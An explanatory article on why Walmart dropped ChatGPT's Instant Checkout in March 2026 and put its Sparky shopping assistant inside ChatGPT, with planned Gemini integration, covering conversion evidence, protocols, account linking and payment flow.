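# Walmart's Sparky assistant inside ChatGPT and Gemini

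## What did Walmart change, and when?

In March 2026, Walmart stopped selling through Instant Checkout, a feature OpenAI had launched six months earlier that let people buy products without leaving a ChatGPT conversation. Walmart instead put its own AI shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and planned to add Sparky to Google's Gemini. People could still find Walmart's products while talking to ChatGPT, but they now bought them through Walmart's software, logged in to a Walmart account.

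About 270 million customers and members visit Walmart's stores and websites in 19 countries each week, according to Walmart (2025), and the company's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $681 billion. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when Instant Checkout opened, Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*. Walmart was trying out what it calls agentic commerce, or shopping in which AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks for a person) do part of the finding, choosing or buying.

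Walmart launched Sparky in June 2025. Shoppers open it with a smiley-face button in the Walmart app, and it finds items, summarises reviews and helps them prepare for occasions, for example by checking the weather at the beach they plan to visit (Modern Retail, 2026). In July 2025, Walmart's technology leaders described Sparky to Fortune (2025) as the shopper-facing member of a group of four "super agents", programs that pass each task to a more specialised agent.

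At an investor conference on 4 March 2026, Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of AI acceleration, product and design, described how customers use Sparky (Walmart, *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026*, 2026). He said they still used the search box to find the vast majority of items in their online carts, mostly groceries such as bananas, bread, milk and eggs. Some used Sparky to automate that weekly shop. For example, if a household replaces its laundry detergent every 56 days, Sparky can offer on day 53 to add more to the cart. Others used it for products that are hard to search for, such as tyres. Few drivers know their tyre size, but they can tell Sparky what car they have and whether they need the tyres today.

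### Three ways to pass on a sale

Danker also gave an example of how a conversation with ChatGPT can end in a purchase. A shopper has just started taking a GLP-1, a type of drug for diabetes and weight loss, and asks ChatGPT what she should know. ChatGPT gives her advice on sleep, exercise and diet, including that she will probably need more protein. A little later, it shows her a protein supplement that Walmart sells. Suppose that earlier in the week she put laundry detergent in her cart in the Walmart app.

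**Native checkout** means that she pays inside the chatbot's interface. She clicks a "Buy" button beside the supplement, confirms the order, shipping and payment, and carries on with the conversation. Walmart receives the order without her visiting its website. Instant Checkout was OpenAI's version of this. Kahn reported that ChatGPT subscribers could pay with the card they already used for their subscription or store another one.

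The feature ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. Merchants use ACP to exchange product data and orders with a chatbot, and the protocol puts payment details in an encrypted token. OpenAI made the standard public so any retailer could build a connection to ChatGPT.

With **click-out**, the shopper taps a link to the supplement and pays on Walmart's website. ChatGPT's shopping results worked this way before Instant Checkout, much as Google search results do. Danker found this disjointed because it sends the shopper to another site, where she first sees a request to accept cookies.

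In March 2026, Walmart put **its own assistant in a window** inside ChatGPT. When the shopper taps the supplement, Sparky opens as a ChatGPT app, a program that an outside company builds to run in a window within the chatbot. She logs in to her Walmart account there (account linking), and the supplement joins the detergent in a single order with her membership benefits applied. She can also stop halfway and finish the order the next day in the Walmart app. Walmart controls the checkout, as it does with a click-out, but the shopper can stay in ChatGPT, as she can with native checkout.

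In January 2026, Google released its own standard for connecting AI agents to retailers, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* describes it as a common language that allows either checkout through Google or a handoff to the merchant's site. UCP therefore doesn't determine which of the three methods a retailer uses. The clothing company Gap chose to sell directly within Gemini through UCP, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Walmart planned to use the same protocol to bring in a shopping service it had built itself.

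### From the pilot to the end of native checkout

OpenAI opened Instant Checkout to users in the United States on 29 September 2025. The first sellers were merchants on the marketplace Etsy, and OpenAI said that more than a million merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify would follow. Walmart announced its deal with OpenAI on 14 October, promising that its customers and members of Sam's Club, its warehouse chain, would "soon" be able to buy through ChatGPT. PPC Land, a marketing news site, later mistakenly called Walmart the original launch partner.

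Sales began in November 2025 with about 200,000 products, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. That is slightly more than the 150,000 to 180,000 items Danker said a typical Walmart supercenter carries, but a tiny fraction of the nearly half a billion on Walmart's online marketplace.

From the beginning, Walmart's executives described the pilot as a first step. In the October announcement, Doug McMillon, then chief executive, named both Sparky and outside partnerships as routes to a new kind of online shopping. CX Dive's coverage of the November earnings call described the Instant Checkout connection as simplistic for now, with changes to come. Fortune (2026) reported that David Guggina, who by May was running Walmart's American business, said in January 2026 that the ChatGPT deal was in "very early days".

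By then Walmart had a second partner, Google. On 11 January 2026 the two companies announced a shopping service for Gemini that Walmart would build and connect through UCP. Walmart (2026) said that customers who linked their accounts would get suggestions based on their past purchases online and in stores, could combine a Gemini order with items already in their Walmart cart, and would keep their membership benefits. The service would open first in the United States and later in other countries. Walmart gave no launch date and did not name Sparky. Fortune reported that purchases through Gemini would begin within months, at first without fresh food, frozen food or marketplace items.

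This plan for Gemini is very close to what Walmart put into ChatGPT ten weeks later. Disappointing sales through Instant Checkout are probably not the whole reason for the change in ChatGPT, since Walmart had already announced much the same design for another chatbot. But by January the company had perhaps two months of results from ChatGPT, so those sales may have influenced the Gemini plan as well.

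At the conference on 4 March, Danker announced the end of native checkout. He called it "the most rudimentary version" of shopping through a chatbot and said, "By this time next month, you will not see that experience anymore." On 18 March, WIRED published his disclosure that the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) was three times lower for products sold inside ChatGPT than for products that required a click-out.

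The replacement arrived on 24 March, when OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a Walmart app inside ChatGPT with account linking, loyalty benefits and Walmart's own payment system. In the same post, OpenAI stepped back from Instant Checkout in general, leaving merchants to use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. It also expanded ACP so that retailers could use the protocol to submit product listings and promotions. Target, Best Buy and The Home Depot were among the retailers already connected for this purpose.

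The Paypers reported on the same day that Walmart had ended its Instant Checkout pilot. Walmart made the change in March, though a copy of the report stored in November 2026 can make it seem to have happened that month.

### When Sparky reached ChatGPT

Danker's remarks on 4 March leave some doubt about whether Sparky had already launched in ChatGPT. He told his interviewer, Morgan Stanley analyst Simeon Gutman, that "we recently launched Sparky inside of ChatGPT", and that vitamin and protein supplements were the two things people bought most from Walmart there. But later in the interview he said that users were currently seeing native checkout, and that Sparky "will travel directly into ChatGPT and Gemini".

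WIRED's report resolves most of the difficulty by linking the supplement sales to Instant Checkout and dating Sparky's arrival in ChatGPT to the following week. OpenAI announced the new Walmart app on the Tuesday of that week. Its post did not say that the app ran on Sparky, but Retail Dive, a trade publication, confirmed this with information from both companies. On 4 March, Danker was probably using Sparky's name as shorthand for everything Walmart sold through ChatGPT. He may instead have meant a small test before the public launch, but no report of one has surfaced. The best date for the public launch is therefore 24 March 2026, and it applies only to ChatGPT in web browsers.

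The Paypers reported that Sparky was open to paying ChatGPT subscribers in March and would reach free users later in the spring. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that its updates were rolling out that week to free and paying users, because OpenAI was describing its new tools for browsing and comparing products in general. Free users could have received those tools before they got Sparky. About the Walmart app, OpenAI said only that it was available in web browsers and would come to phones later.

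### What followed

Most of the next steps that Walmart and its partners had in view in March 2026 lack any later confirmation.

| Where Sparky was to run | Position in March 2026 | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in web browsers | Live from 24 March (OpenAI) | Not needed for the launch; none found of its status in November |
| ChatGPT on iOS and Android phones | To follow "shortly" (OpenAI) | None found |
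| ChatGPT for free users | Expected later in spring (The Paypers) | None found |
| Gemini | Planned for April (The Paypers) | None found |
| Claude, Anthropic's chatbot | Under discussion (The Paypers) | None found |

Gemini is the most important gap, since Walmart had presented it as equal to ChatGPT. Some of the groundwork was in place by 19 March, when Google added a cart function to UCP (Gupta, 2026, *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates*). The Next Web reported that the March update also let shoppers link their identity to keep their loyalty benefits. Walmart's January plan had called for combined carts and membership benefits, so an April launch was at least technically plausible.

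In May 2026, Google announced a separate product, Universal Cart, which is Google's own shopping cart and can hold items from several retailers. According to Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop*, people would be able to pay with Google Pay or transfer their items to the merchant's site, and the cart would reach Search and Gemini in the United States that summer. Google listed Walmart among the merchants where shoppers could try these checkout features "soon". This shows that Walmart was still working with Google in May, but not that Sparky was running in Gemini, because a shopper could use Universal Cart to buy from Walmart without opening Sparky.

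Walmart's own statements do not make clear whether the Gemini version had opened. On its page about AI agents, Walmart writes that it has "announced integrations with ChatGPT and Gemini", which would be true either way. On the earnings call in May, Guggina said that Sparky was live in the app, on the web and in stores, according to Barchart, a financial news site. John Furner, McMillon's successor as chief executive, said on the same call that Sparky's weekly users had more than doubled during the quarter.

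By autumn, Walmart's Sparky announcements were about its own shops and new countries. On 30 October 2026 the company added six functions for American shoppers, including one that turns a photo of a handwritten list into a filled cart. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes Sparky at the time as an agent that Walmart runs in its app, on its website and in its stores, and reports that voice functions were due throughout the chain by the end of the year. Sparky reached Canada the same day, according to *Walmart Canada launches AI shopping assistant Sparky* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). On 5 November, *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026) reported that Walmart was also expanding it to Mexico, with Spanish and French among its languages.

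Walmart had meanwhile opened another route for AI shopping. Its *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (21 October 2026) introduced the Agent Gateway, which lets approved outside agents search Walmart's shop and buy from it.

As of early December 2026, the launch in ChatGPT's web version is certain, and the rest of the March programme is unconfirmed. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that Walmart dropped any of it. Companies often extend a service to phones or to free users without a press release, and Walmart had little reason to mention ChatGPT in an announcement about photographing shopping lists. A launch in Gemini would be harder to overlook, because the chief executives of Walmart's American business and of Google both put their names to the January announcement.

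## Why did selling through ChatGPT's own checkout disappoint Walmart?

People who saw a Walmart product they could buy inside ChatGPT were a third as likely to buy it as people who saw one they had to buy on Walmart's website, Danker told WIRED in March 2026. He blamed the design of Instant Checkout, which handled one item at a time, while Walmart's customers usually fill a cart over several days. His explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it because the two groups of products differed in more than their checkout.

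### The comparison behind the figure

During the pilot, ChatGPT showed about 200,000 Walmart products with Instant Checkout, while others, including televisions, came only with a link to Walmart's website. WIRED defined the conversion rate as the share of people shown an item who went on to buy it, and reported that this rate was "three times lower" for the Instant Checkout products, meaning one third of the rate for the linked products.

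The pilot was a poor test of the checkout because the products with a "Buy" button were different from those with a link, and the people who saw each group had asked ChatGPT different questions. In a fair test, OpenAI would take one product and choose at random which users saw a "Buy" button and which saw a link. Any clear difference in sales would then come from the checkout.

Walmart published only the ratio between the two rates. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) gives a conversion rate of under 1% for the buy button, against an industry average of 3–4%. Those numbers would fit a threefold gap, but the newsletter cites no source for them and does not tie them to Walmart.

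Many later reports restated the result loosely, as in the headline of Goodwin's *Walmart: ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than website*. Both groups of shoppers started in ChatGPT, so the figure does not compare ChatGPT users with people who go directly to Walmart's website. MarTech's *Walmart says ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than its own website* went further, stating that moving the checkout into the chatbot "reduced conversion rates by about 66%". That would be true only if the same products, shown to similar people, had sold three times as well through a link.

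The comparison also depends on who counts as a potential buyer. Goodwin compares purchases in ChatGPT with those made "when users clicked through", which could mean that the click-out rate excludes everyone who saw a link and didn't tap it. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that ChatGPT shows each group of products to 100,000 people. Inside the chat, 1,000 people buy, or 1%. In the click-out group, 10,000 people tap the link and 300 buy, which is 3% of those who tapped but only 0.3% of those who saw the product. If only people who tapped are counted in the click-out group, the in-chat rate is three times lower, even though the chat produced more than three times as many orders.

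WIRED's definition avoids this problem by counting everyone who saw an item. How Walmart obtained that count is less clear. *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* (Mishra, 2026) summarises a CNBC report in which an Etsy spokesperson said that Instant Checkout mainly let merchants see transactions after the purchase. If Walmart could see only that much, it needed OpenAI's data to know how many people had seen each product.

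### What a threefold gap could mean

The missing conversion rates matter because the same threefold gap can mean a large or small difference in orders. Suppose again that ChatGPT shows each group of products to 100,000 people. If the rates are 3% for click-out products and 1% for in-chat products, they bring 3,000 and 1,000 orders, a difference of 2,000. If the rates are 0.3% and 0.1%, they bring 300 and 100 orders, a difference of 200.

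A different mix of products could also cause part of the gap. Suppose 6% of people who ask ChatGPT what to buy order through a link, compared with 1% of people who ask for advice and happen to see a product. If click-out products appear more often to the first group, that would raise their order rate.

| Invented example | Click-out products | In-chat products, if the checkout made no difference | In-chat products, with a threefold gap |
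|---|---|---|---|
| People asking what to buy | 40,000 people, 2,400 orders | 10,000 people, 600 orders | 10,000 people, 400 orders |
| People asking for advice | 60,000 people, 600 orders | 90,000 people, 900 orders | 90,000 people, 600 orders |
| Total | 3,000 orders (3%) | 1,500 orders (1.5%) | 1,000 orders (1%) |

In this example, the mix alone halves the conversion rate, from 3% to 1.5%. The checkout then loses a third of the remaining orders, which is a real problem but much smaller than the two-thirds loss MarTech inferred.

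The mix could also hide a larger defect in the checkout. If 70,000 of the people who saw in-chat products had been asking what to buy, an equally good checkout would have brought 4,500 orders. The actual checkout brought 1,000, so it would have lost nearly four fifths of those orders.

The evidence about the real mix conflicts. The supplements that sold best inside ChatGPT came up in conversations about GLP-1 drugs, which people hadn't started in order to shop. In a 13 January interview, transcribed in Walmart's *ICR Conference* (2026), Danker said that AI chats were generating orders for things people need to discuss first, such as a television that fits a particular wall, but Walmart sold televisions only by click-out. Both facts suggest that the in-chat products faced less willing buyers. But according to PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next*, Walmart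 already knew that a single-item checkout suited televisions badly. If it chose the other products in the same way, the 200,000 it sold in the chat were the ones with the best chance of selling there.

### Explanations for the low rate

Danker's main explanation was that shoppers did not want to order each product separately. He told WIRED that customers feared they would "receive five boxes when they actually just want it all in one". At launch, Instant Checkout let people buy only single items, as McConnon reported in *AI shops, so you don’t drop*. OpenAI planned to add multi-item carts later, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*.

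Danker had made a similar argument in January, two months before WIRED published the conversion figure. He said that Walmart very rarely finds people buying one item, and that shoppers constantly wonder how many extra boxes and orders they are creating (Walmart). This gives the explanation some support from outside the pilot, since he was describing how people use Walmart's own shop. But he was also promoting the company's new plan for Gemini, which included a combined cart. He did not cite a survey in either interview, or a count of shoppers who gave up when they saw that an item would ship alone.

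Walmart's customers often build an order in stages, PPC Land reported. They might add peanut butter in the app, for example, and a birthday gift on the website a day or two later. Instant Checkout could not add a product to a cart already started elsewhere. Danker said on 4 March that most of Walmart's orders come from members (Walmart). Members had a good reason to wait and put the item in a cart where their benefits applied. Walmart may therefore have made some of the missing sales later in its own app, where they would not have been counted in the pilot's results.

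This explanation cannot cover everyone, though, because someone new to Walmart has no half-filled cart there. Danker also told WIRED that heavy ChatGPT users tend not to be typical Walmart customers, PPC Land reported.

Fees on small orders may have put shoppers off. The products that sold well in the pilot tended to cost enough to avoid shipping charges or small-basket fees, according to PPC Land. More than half of all orders came from the automotive, beauty, home management, hardware and tools categories. A cheap item that adds no delivery cost to a full cart can look like bad value when bought alone with a fee. However, Walmart did not say how many of the 200,000 products belonged to each category, so the orders may just reflect which products were available.

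Danker gave the example of a customer who buys a television without being reminded to add HDMI cables and then can't connect it. The missing reminder helps explain Walmart's dissatisfaction better than it explains the low conversion rate, because televisions were not among the products sold in the chat and a missing suggestion usually makes an order smaller rather than preventing it. In Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), Marshal Cohen of the market research company Circana said that retailers want to show customers their other products, and argued that they otherwise end up merely refilling orders.

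PPC Land attributed the result partly to shoppers trusting ChatGPT's payment process less than Walmart's. OpenAI had tried to prevent this. Users had to agree explicitly to each step of a purchase, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025), and each payment token worked only for a specific amount and merchant. Subscribers with a card on file did not have to give OpenAI new payment details.

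Clayton Nelson of the travel company Expedia told Modern Retail that customers want to book with a brand they trust rather than inside an AI platform. But Expedia has an interest in that being true, and booking a holiday is a bigger risk than buying protein powder. Distrust may well have put some Walmart shoppers off, but the evidence for it is weak.

Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, told investors on 3 March that a checkout involves subscriptions, inventory, shipping and taxes as well as payment (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Chatbots often had poor information about these. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* describes chatbots showing out-of-stock products, and exclusive products that merchants had never meant to sell there. Futurism noted that a slightly outdated price or product detail could make a transaction fail.

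Shopify has the best evidence that data quality matters. It found that shoppers who came from AI searches using its live catalogue converted at twice the rate of those from AI searches in general, which often rely on outdated information copied from websites (Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026)). That result concerns visits to merchants' shops, not Instant Checkout. Bad data would also have hurt both groups of Walmart products, though it could have widened the gap between them if errors did more harm inside the chat. On Walmart's website, a shopper who finds an item out of stock can choose another, while a failed payment in ChatGPT may end the purchase.

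As of February 2026, OpenAI had not built a system to collect and pay state sales taxes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*. This was probably a bigger obstacle to signing up merchants than to persuading Walmart's shoppers to buy.

The single-item design is the most convincing explanation because it accounts for several problems. A shared cart would have removed the extra boxes, let people add to an order they had already started, and helped them avoid fees on small purchases.

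### What happened to other merchants

Finkelstein said on 3 March 2026 that only "about a dozen" Shopify merchants were using agentic commerce technology (Marketing Brew), far from the million that OpenAI had expected. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that this number covered Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as well as ChatGPT. Shopify had earlier told Forrester that closer to 30 merchants were live in ChatGPT and that the number was rising. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but both are tiny for a company with millions of merchants.

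Most of those merchants never had a chance to use the feature, so its limited adoption is not evidence that shoppers rejected it. Finkelstein blamed limited access on the AI companies' side. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had to connect each retailer individually, and The Logic wrote that only a handful of bigger brands had early access. Shopify's chief financial officer said at the same conference that thousands more merchants would be live on AI applications within weeks, according to Reuters' *Shopify President Says Agentic Commerce Has The Opportunity To Increase E-Commerce's Total*. Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was moving purchases out of its own checkout.

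Etsy is a better test of demand because millions of its items were available through Instant Checkout. A spokesperson told Modern Retail that the feature had not produced a large volume of sales, though ChatGPT's recommendations were bringing useful traffic to Etsy's own site. Etsy did not publish a conversion rate, but its experience is a reason to doubt that Walmart's explanation is complete. People often go to Etsy for one particular handmade or vintage object, so they are less likely than Walmart's customers to have a week's shopping in a cart. If they also rarely bought inside ChatGPT, something besides the cart was probably discouraging them.

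People may have been happy to ask ChatGPT about products but preferred to buy them elsewhere. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's staff had noticed this, citing one person familiar with the project, but it also said the reasons for OpenAI's change of plan were unclear. The Decoder and Retail Systems repeated the claim with its source, while Futurism presented it as a finding from OpenAI's data. These reports should count as one piece of evidence, from an anonymous source.

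A March 2026 survey by the research company Forrester provides some separate support. Among adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly used AI chatbots to find answers, completing a purchase inside the chatbot was the least common use, and asking general questions and researching products were the two most common. But Instant Checkout was open only to users in the United States and had few sellers, so many of these people could not have used it.

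The grocery delivery company Instacart, which had its own ChatGPT app, told Modern Retail that only a very small percentage of its orders began with AI agents. Low sales were therefore not unique to OpenAI's checkout, and a retailer that replaces it with an app may still get few orders. This is consistent with Walmart's figure, which measures the share of people shown a product who bought it, because an app can have a high share of buyers and still sell little if few people use it.

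### A bad idea or a bad first version?

OpenAI blamed the inflexibility of Instant Checkout's "initial version". Modern Retail's reporting supports this explanation. In October 2025, before Walmart's pilot began, an executive at a large specialty retailer told the publication that the feature would need several additions to be ready for general use, including live stock information, coupons, loyalty programmes and collection from stores. Modern Retail concluded that Instant Checkout "never got there".

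All of these functions are possible inside a chatbot. In March, Google added cart and loyalty functions that OpenAI had not fully delivered (Mishra). The same week Walmart replaced native checkout in ChatGPT, Gap decided to sell directly inside Gemini (Axios). Retail Brew's *Why agentic shopping adoption remains low despite the hype* argues that OpenAI may have moved too fast for shoppers, but that the feature was not necessarily a failure.

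Part of the case against the idea itself comes from social media. By August 2025, Meta had phased out native checkout on Facebook and Instagram and sent shoppers back to merchants' websites, PPC Land reported. Meta did this despite having a huge audience and no dependence on chatbots. Its stated reason was to give businesses more control, which concerns what merchants wanted rather than how shoppers behaved.

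Microsoft has published more encouraging numbers for Copilot. Its internal data showed 53% more purchases within 30 minutes on shopping journeys that involved the chatbot, and 194% higher conversion when people clearly intended to shop (PPC Land). But these figures do not compare a checkout inside the chatbot with a link to a shop, so they neither contradict Walmart's result nor show that native checkout works.

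The evidence is much stronger against OpenAI's first version of checkout than against native checkout in general. Gap's sales through Gemini should be a fairer test of native checkout because Google's system can handle several items in one order, although clothing shoppers may care less about combining items than grocery shoppers do.

Even a native checkout that shoppers liked might not satisfy retailers. Etsy said its own app could give it more data about shoppers before they buy (Mishra), and Cohen asked why a retailer would hand control of its customers to another company. Walmart had the same interest. Danker's account of what shoppers disliked about Instant Checkout may be correct, but it also supported a replacement that put Walmart back in charge of the sale.

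## What happens, step by step, when Sparky opens inside a chatbot?

A purchase through Sparky in ChatGPT starts in OpenAI's software. When the shopper taps a Walmart product, a window opens in the chat and Walmart's software takes over. Walmart's servers hold the cart, recognise the shopper's membership and process the order, while ChatGPT displays the chat around the window.

Three weeks before the launch, Danker gave the fullest public account of these steps in the interview that Walmart transcribed. OpenAI's launch announcement confirmed only some of them. The technical detail comes from OpenAI's developer guides, which explain how any outside company builds such an app (OpenAI now calls it a "plugin") and don't discuss Walmart. No hands-on test of Sparky in either chatbot has surfaced, so parts of the sequence are based on Walmart's plans and on what OpenAI's technology allows.

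### The question and the tap

When the shopper in Danker's example asks ChatGPT about her new GLP-1 drug, only OpenAI's software is running. ChatGPT's model generates the advice, including whether a product would help, and selects which retailers' products to show. This requires a current record of what Walmart sells, but Walmart doesn't need to know who is asking. Retailers can send such data through ACP, but Walmart was not among the seven that OpenAI named in March as doing so, so it is unclear how its listings get into ChatGPT.

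When the shopper taps a protein supplement, ChatGPT has to send her choice to Walmart's software. ChatGPT apps communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. According to OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server*, the merchant runs a server that offers "tools", or functions that ChatGPT can call, such as a product search. Some tools also return a small web page, which ChatGPT shows in an isolated frame. The frame can be a card in the conversation, a scrollable row of products or a full screen.

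How much of the conversation reaches Walmart depends on what information its tools take as input. If a tool takes only a product number, Walmart would learn that someone wants this supplement, but if it also takes a description of the shopper's needs, Walmart could learn about the GLP-1 drug too. OpenAI's system allows both designs, and its announcement did not specify which one Walmart uses.

Once the window is open, the shopper has two assistants. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's message box stays on the screen even when an app fills the rest of it. If she types there, OpenAI's model reads the message and can call Walmart's tools, while Walmart's software can respond directly if she taps a button in the window. The window can also send her selection to ChatGPT's model, so the model can answer a question such as "Does this one contain milk?"

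Danker expected Sparky and the chatbot to behave differently. He said chatbots tend to prolong a conversation and end their answers by offering to make a graph or a PDF. Walmart designed Sparky to solve the shopper's problem as quickly as possible.

He also said that Sparky chooses which items to show in the window and in what order. In OpenAI's recommended design, one tool fetches the data and another draws the window, so that ChatGPT's model can narrow down the results in between. Walmart could make this choice itself by having its server return a finished selection.

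### Logging in

To use her own cart, the shopper has to link her Walmart account to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Authentication* tells merchants to do this with OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets one service act for a person at another without learning her password. Applied to Walmart, the process would run as follows:

1. ChatGPT asks Walmart's server where customers log in and which permissions it can request.
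2. ChatGPT sends the shopper to Walmart's login page.
3. She logs in there and agrees to the permissions.
4. Walmart's login system gives ChatGPT a temporary code, which ChatGPT exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that represents her permission.
5. ChatGPT attaches the token to its later requests. Each time, Walmart's server checks that the token is genuine and current, and that it covers what ChatGPT is asking for.

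A thief who intercepted the temporary code could not use it, because ChatGPT also has to prove that it started the login. Walmart alone is responsible for the final check. OpenAI warns merchants never to rely on the AI model to decide who may see an account.

Walmart can delay the login, because merchants mark each tool as open to everyone or restricted to logged-in users. It could show the supplement's price to anyone and ask the shopper to log in when she adds it to her cart. As Danker describes it, she is logged in by the time Sparky takes over. ChatGPT can keep using the link, so she should not have to log in again for every purchase, but an expired token may send her back to the login page.

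### One cart on two screens

Albu (2026) reported on the day of the launch, in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*, that shoppers who log in can synchronise their carts. In the design that OpenAI recommends, the only cart is on the merchant's server, and the window displays it.

Suppose the shopper put laundry detergent in her cart in the Walmart app on Tuesday. On Thursday she taps "Add" beside the protein supplement in ChatGPT. The window sends the request to Walmart's server, which checks it, adds the supplement and returns the updated cart. The window now shows both products, and so does the Walmart app, because it reads the same record.

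This is also why she could stop halfway and finish on Friday in the Walmart app, as Danker promised. The cart would still be there, though ChatGPT might lose temporary details such as a filter she had set in the window. The token identifies her account to Walmart's server, which looks up her membership and applies the right fees and prices.

ChatGPT's model doesn't have to receive the contents of a shopper's cart, such as detergent. According to OpenAI, a merchant can mark part of its server's reply as hidden from the model or let the window fetch data directly from the merchant's own systems. But OpenAI also asks merchants to give the model enough information to complete the task if the window fails to load. A merchant that follows this advice closely may end up sending the model much of the cart's contents.

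### How Sparky chooses its suggestions

Once the shopper is logged in, Sparky can suggest products to go with the supplement. Danker said it would use her past purchases, including those in stores, just as it does in Walmart's app. Mohanbir Sawhney of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management describes Sparky as working across Walmart's catalogue, stock, pricing and delivery systems. In Danker's example, if a driver needs tyres today, Sparky offers only those in the local supercenter, but it can offer a few more if the driver can wait until tomorrow.

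Sparky combines open models, which other companies can download and run, with models trained on Walmart's own data, and sends different questions to different models. In one example from Walmart's *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025), a shopper asks about a current sporting event and then wants the right jersey for it. A general model might handle the question about the event, while one trained on Walmart's data might be better at finding the jersey.

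Inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's model runs before all of these. In the GLP-1 example, it recommends more protein and picks out a supplement before Sparky opens. The first thing Sparky decides is what to show next.

### Payment and delivery

The shopper pays through Walmart, but exactly how the last step works is uncertain. OpenAI's current guide gives most merchants of physical goods two options. The app can link to a checkout page on the merchant's website, which OpenAI recommends. For eligible purchases, the shopper can instead stay in the window and choose a card already saved with the merchant, whose server then processes the purchase and sends back the result.

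Danker said that the shopping would happen "directly within ChatGPT", which fits the saved card better than the link. If Walmart uses the link, the shopper still has to leave ChatGPT to finish the purchase, but her cart will already be filled.

The difference would matter most to new customers. Under OpenAI's rules, the saved-card option cannot collect new payment details, so someone who has never paid Walmart online would probably have to visit its website or app first. A customer with a saved card could buy the supplement and the detergent with a few taps.

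Walmart handles everything after payment. Its staff and delivery partners get the goods to the shopper, and its systems deal with refunds and sales tax.

### How the Gemini version differs

Walmart planned much the same process for Gemini, but the details come only from announcements and early reports. Gemini would show products from Walmart and Sam's Club when they were relevant. Walmart's example, from January 2026, was someone asking about camping equipment. The conversation would not have to start with shopping. *Walmart teams with Alphabet for AI-assisted shopping on Gemini* (Kang, 2026) describes a person asking how to get a wine stain out of a rug. If Gemini detected that the person might want to buy something, it could then link to cleaning products at Walmart.

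The handover would run through UCP, which Google developed with partners including Shopify, Target, Etsy and Walmart. Particle.news' *Google Launches Open UCP With Walmart To Enable Native AI Checkout* reports Danker as saying that Gemini's agent would work with Walmart's agent to link the shopper's profile and cart. UCP gives the two companies a shared format for this information, so Gemini can pass on a product or a cart that Walmart's systems can read.

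The open standard behind ChatGPT's apps also covers the window, including how it loads and exchanges messages with the chatbot. OpenAI notes that the same window can run in any compatible chatbot, so Walmart could reuse part of its work elsewhere. In its January announcement, however, Walmart named only UCP as the route into Gemini.

Early reports disagreed about where shoppers using Gemini would pay. Particle.news reported that they would pay in the chat with Google Pay, while eCommerceNews US described Gemini sending them to the retailer's own checkout. UCP allows both. Walmart's checkout is more likely, because Albu reported in March that purchases from both chatbots would go through Walmart's system under the new model. Walmart could still accept Google Pay there.

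According to Kang, Gemini was at first to offer clothing, household supplies, entertainment and some food, but no fresh or frozen food and nothing from Walmart's marketplace. That would have excluded much of the weekly grocery shop and most of Walmart's online range. The GLP-1 shopper could have bought protein powder sold directly by Walmart, but not fresh chicken.

The exclusions are also hard to reconcile with Walmart's promise to combine a Gemini order with whatever was already in the shopper's cart, because many of those carts contain milk. Perhaps Gemini would not have shown fresh food but would have let shoppers pay for any they had added elsewhere. The announcement did not explain this.

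| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the description | Public launch in March 2026 | Plans from January and March 2026 |
| Connection to Walmart | ChatGPT app | UCP |
| Payment | Walmart's system | Probably Walmart's system; reports differ |
| Devices | Web browsers, with iOS and Android to follow | Web browsers and the Gemini phone app |
| First users | Paying subscribers at least; reports differ on free users | People in the United States, then other countries |
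| Goods left out at first | No list published at launch | Fresh food, frozen food and marketplace items |
| Sam's Club | Not mentioned at launch | Included |

### What Sparky could do by November 2026

By November, Sparky could do much more in Walmart's own app than anyone had confirmed inside a chatbot. The most elaborate function added on 30 October turns a photo of a shopping list into a cart. Rijo describes an example published by Walmart in which Sparky matched a handwritten holiday list to nine products costing $64.21. It checked the shopper's usual store, found that the bin bags she had bought before were out of stock, and recommended options for items she had never bought.

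Shoppers could also upload a picture of a stain. In Walmart's example, hot chocolate has spilled on a sweater, and Sparky explains how to clean it, warns that the red and green yarn could bleed, and then shows stain removers. Sparky could also write a recipe and put the ingredients in the cart, or suggest healthier substitutes for a favourite dish, according to Silberstein. In stores, it could make a shelf label flash to help a shopper find a product.

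These functions leave Sparky with more decisions to make. A list that just says "paper plates" doesn't specify a brand, size or price. The research company EMARKETER cautioned in *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky* that Sparky was "not yet fully reliable". A shopper who checks the cart before paying can easily fix a wrong guess about paper plates, but part of the appeal of a ready-made cart is not having to check every item.

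| Function | Walmart's own app, website or stores | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
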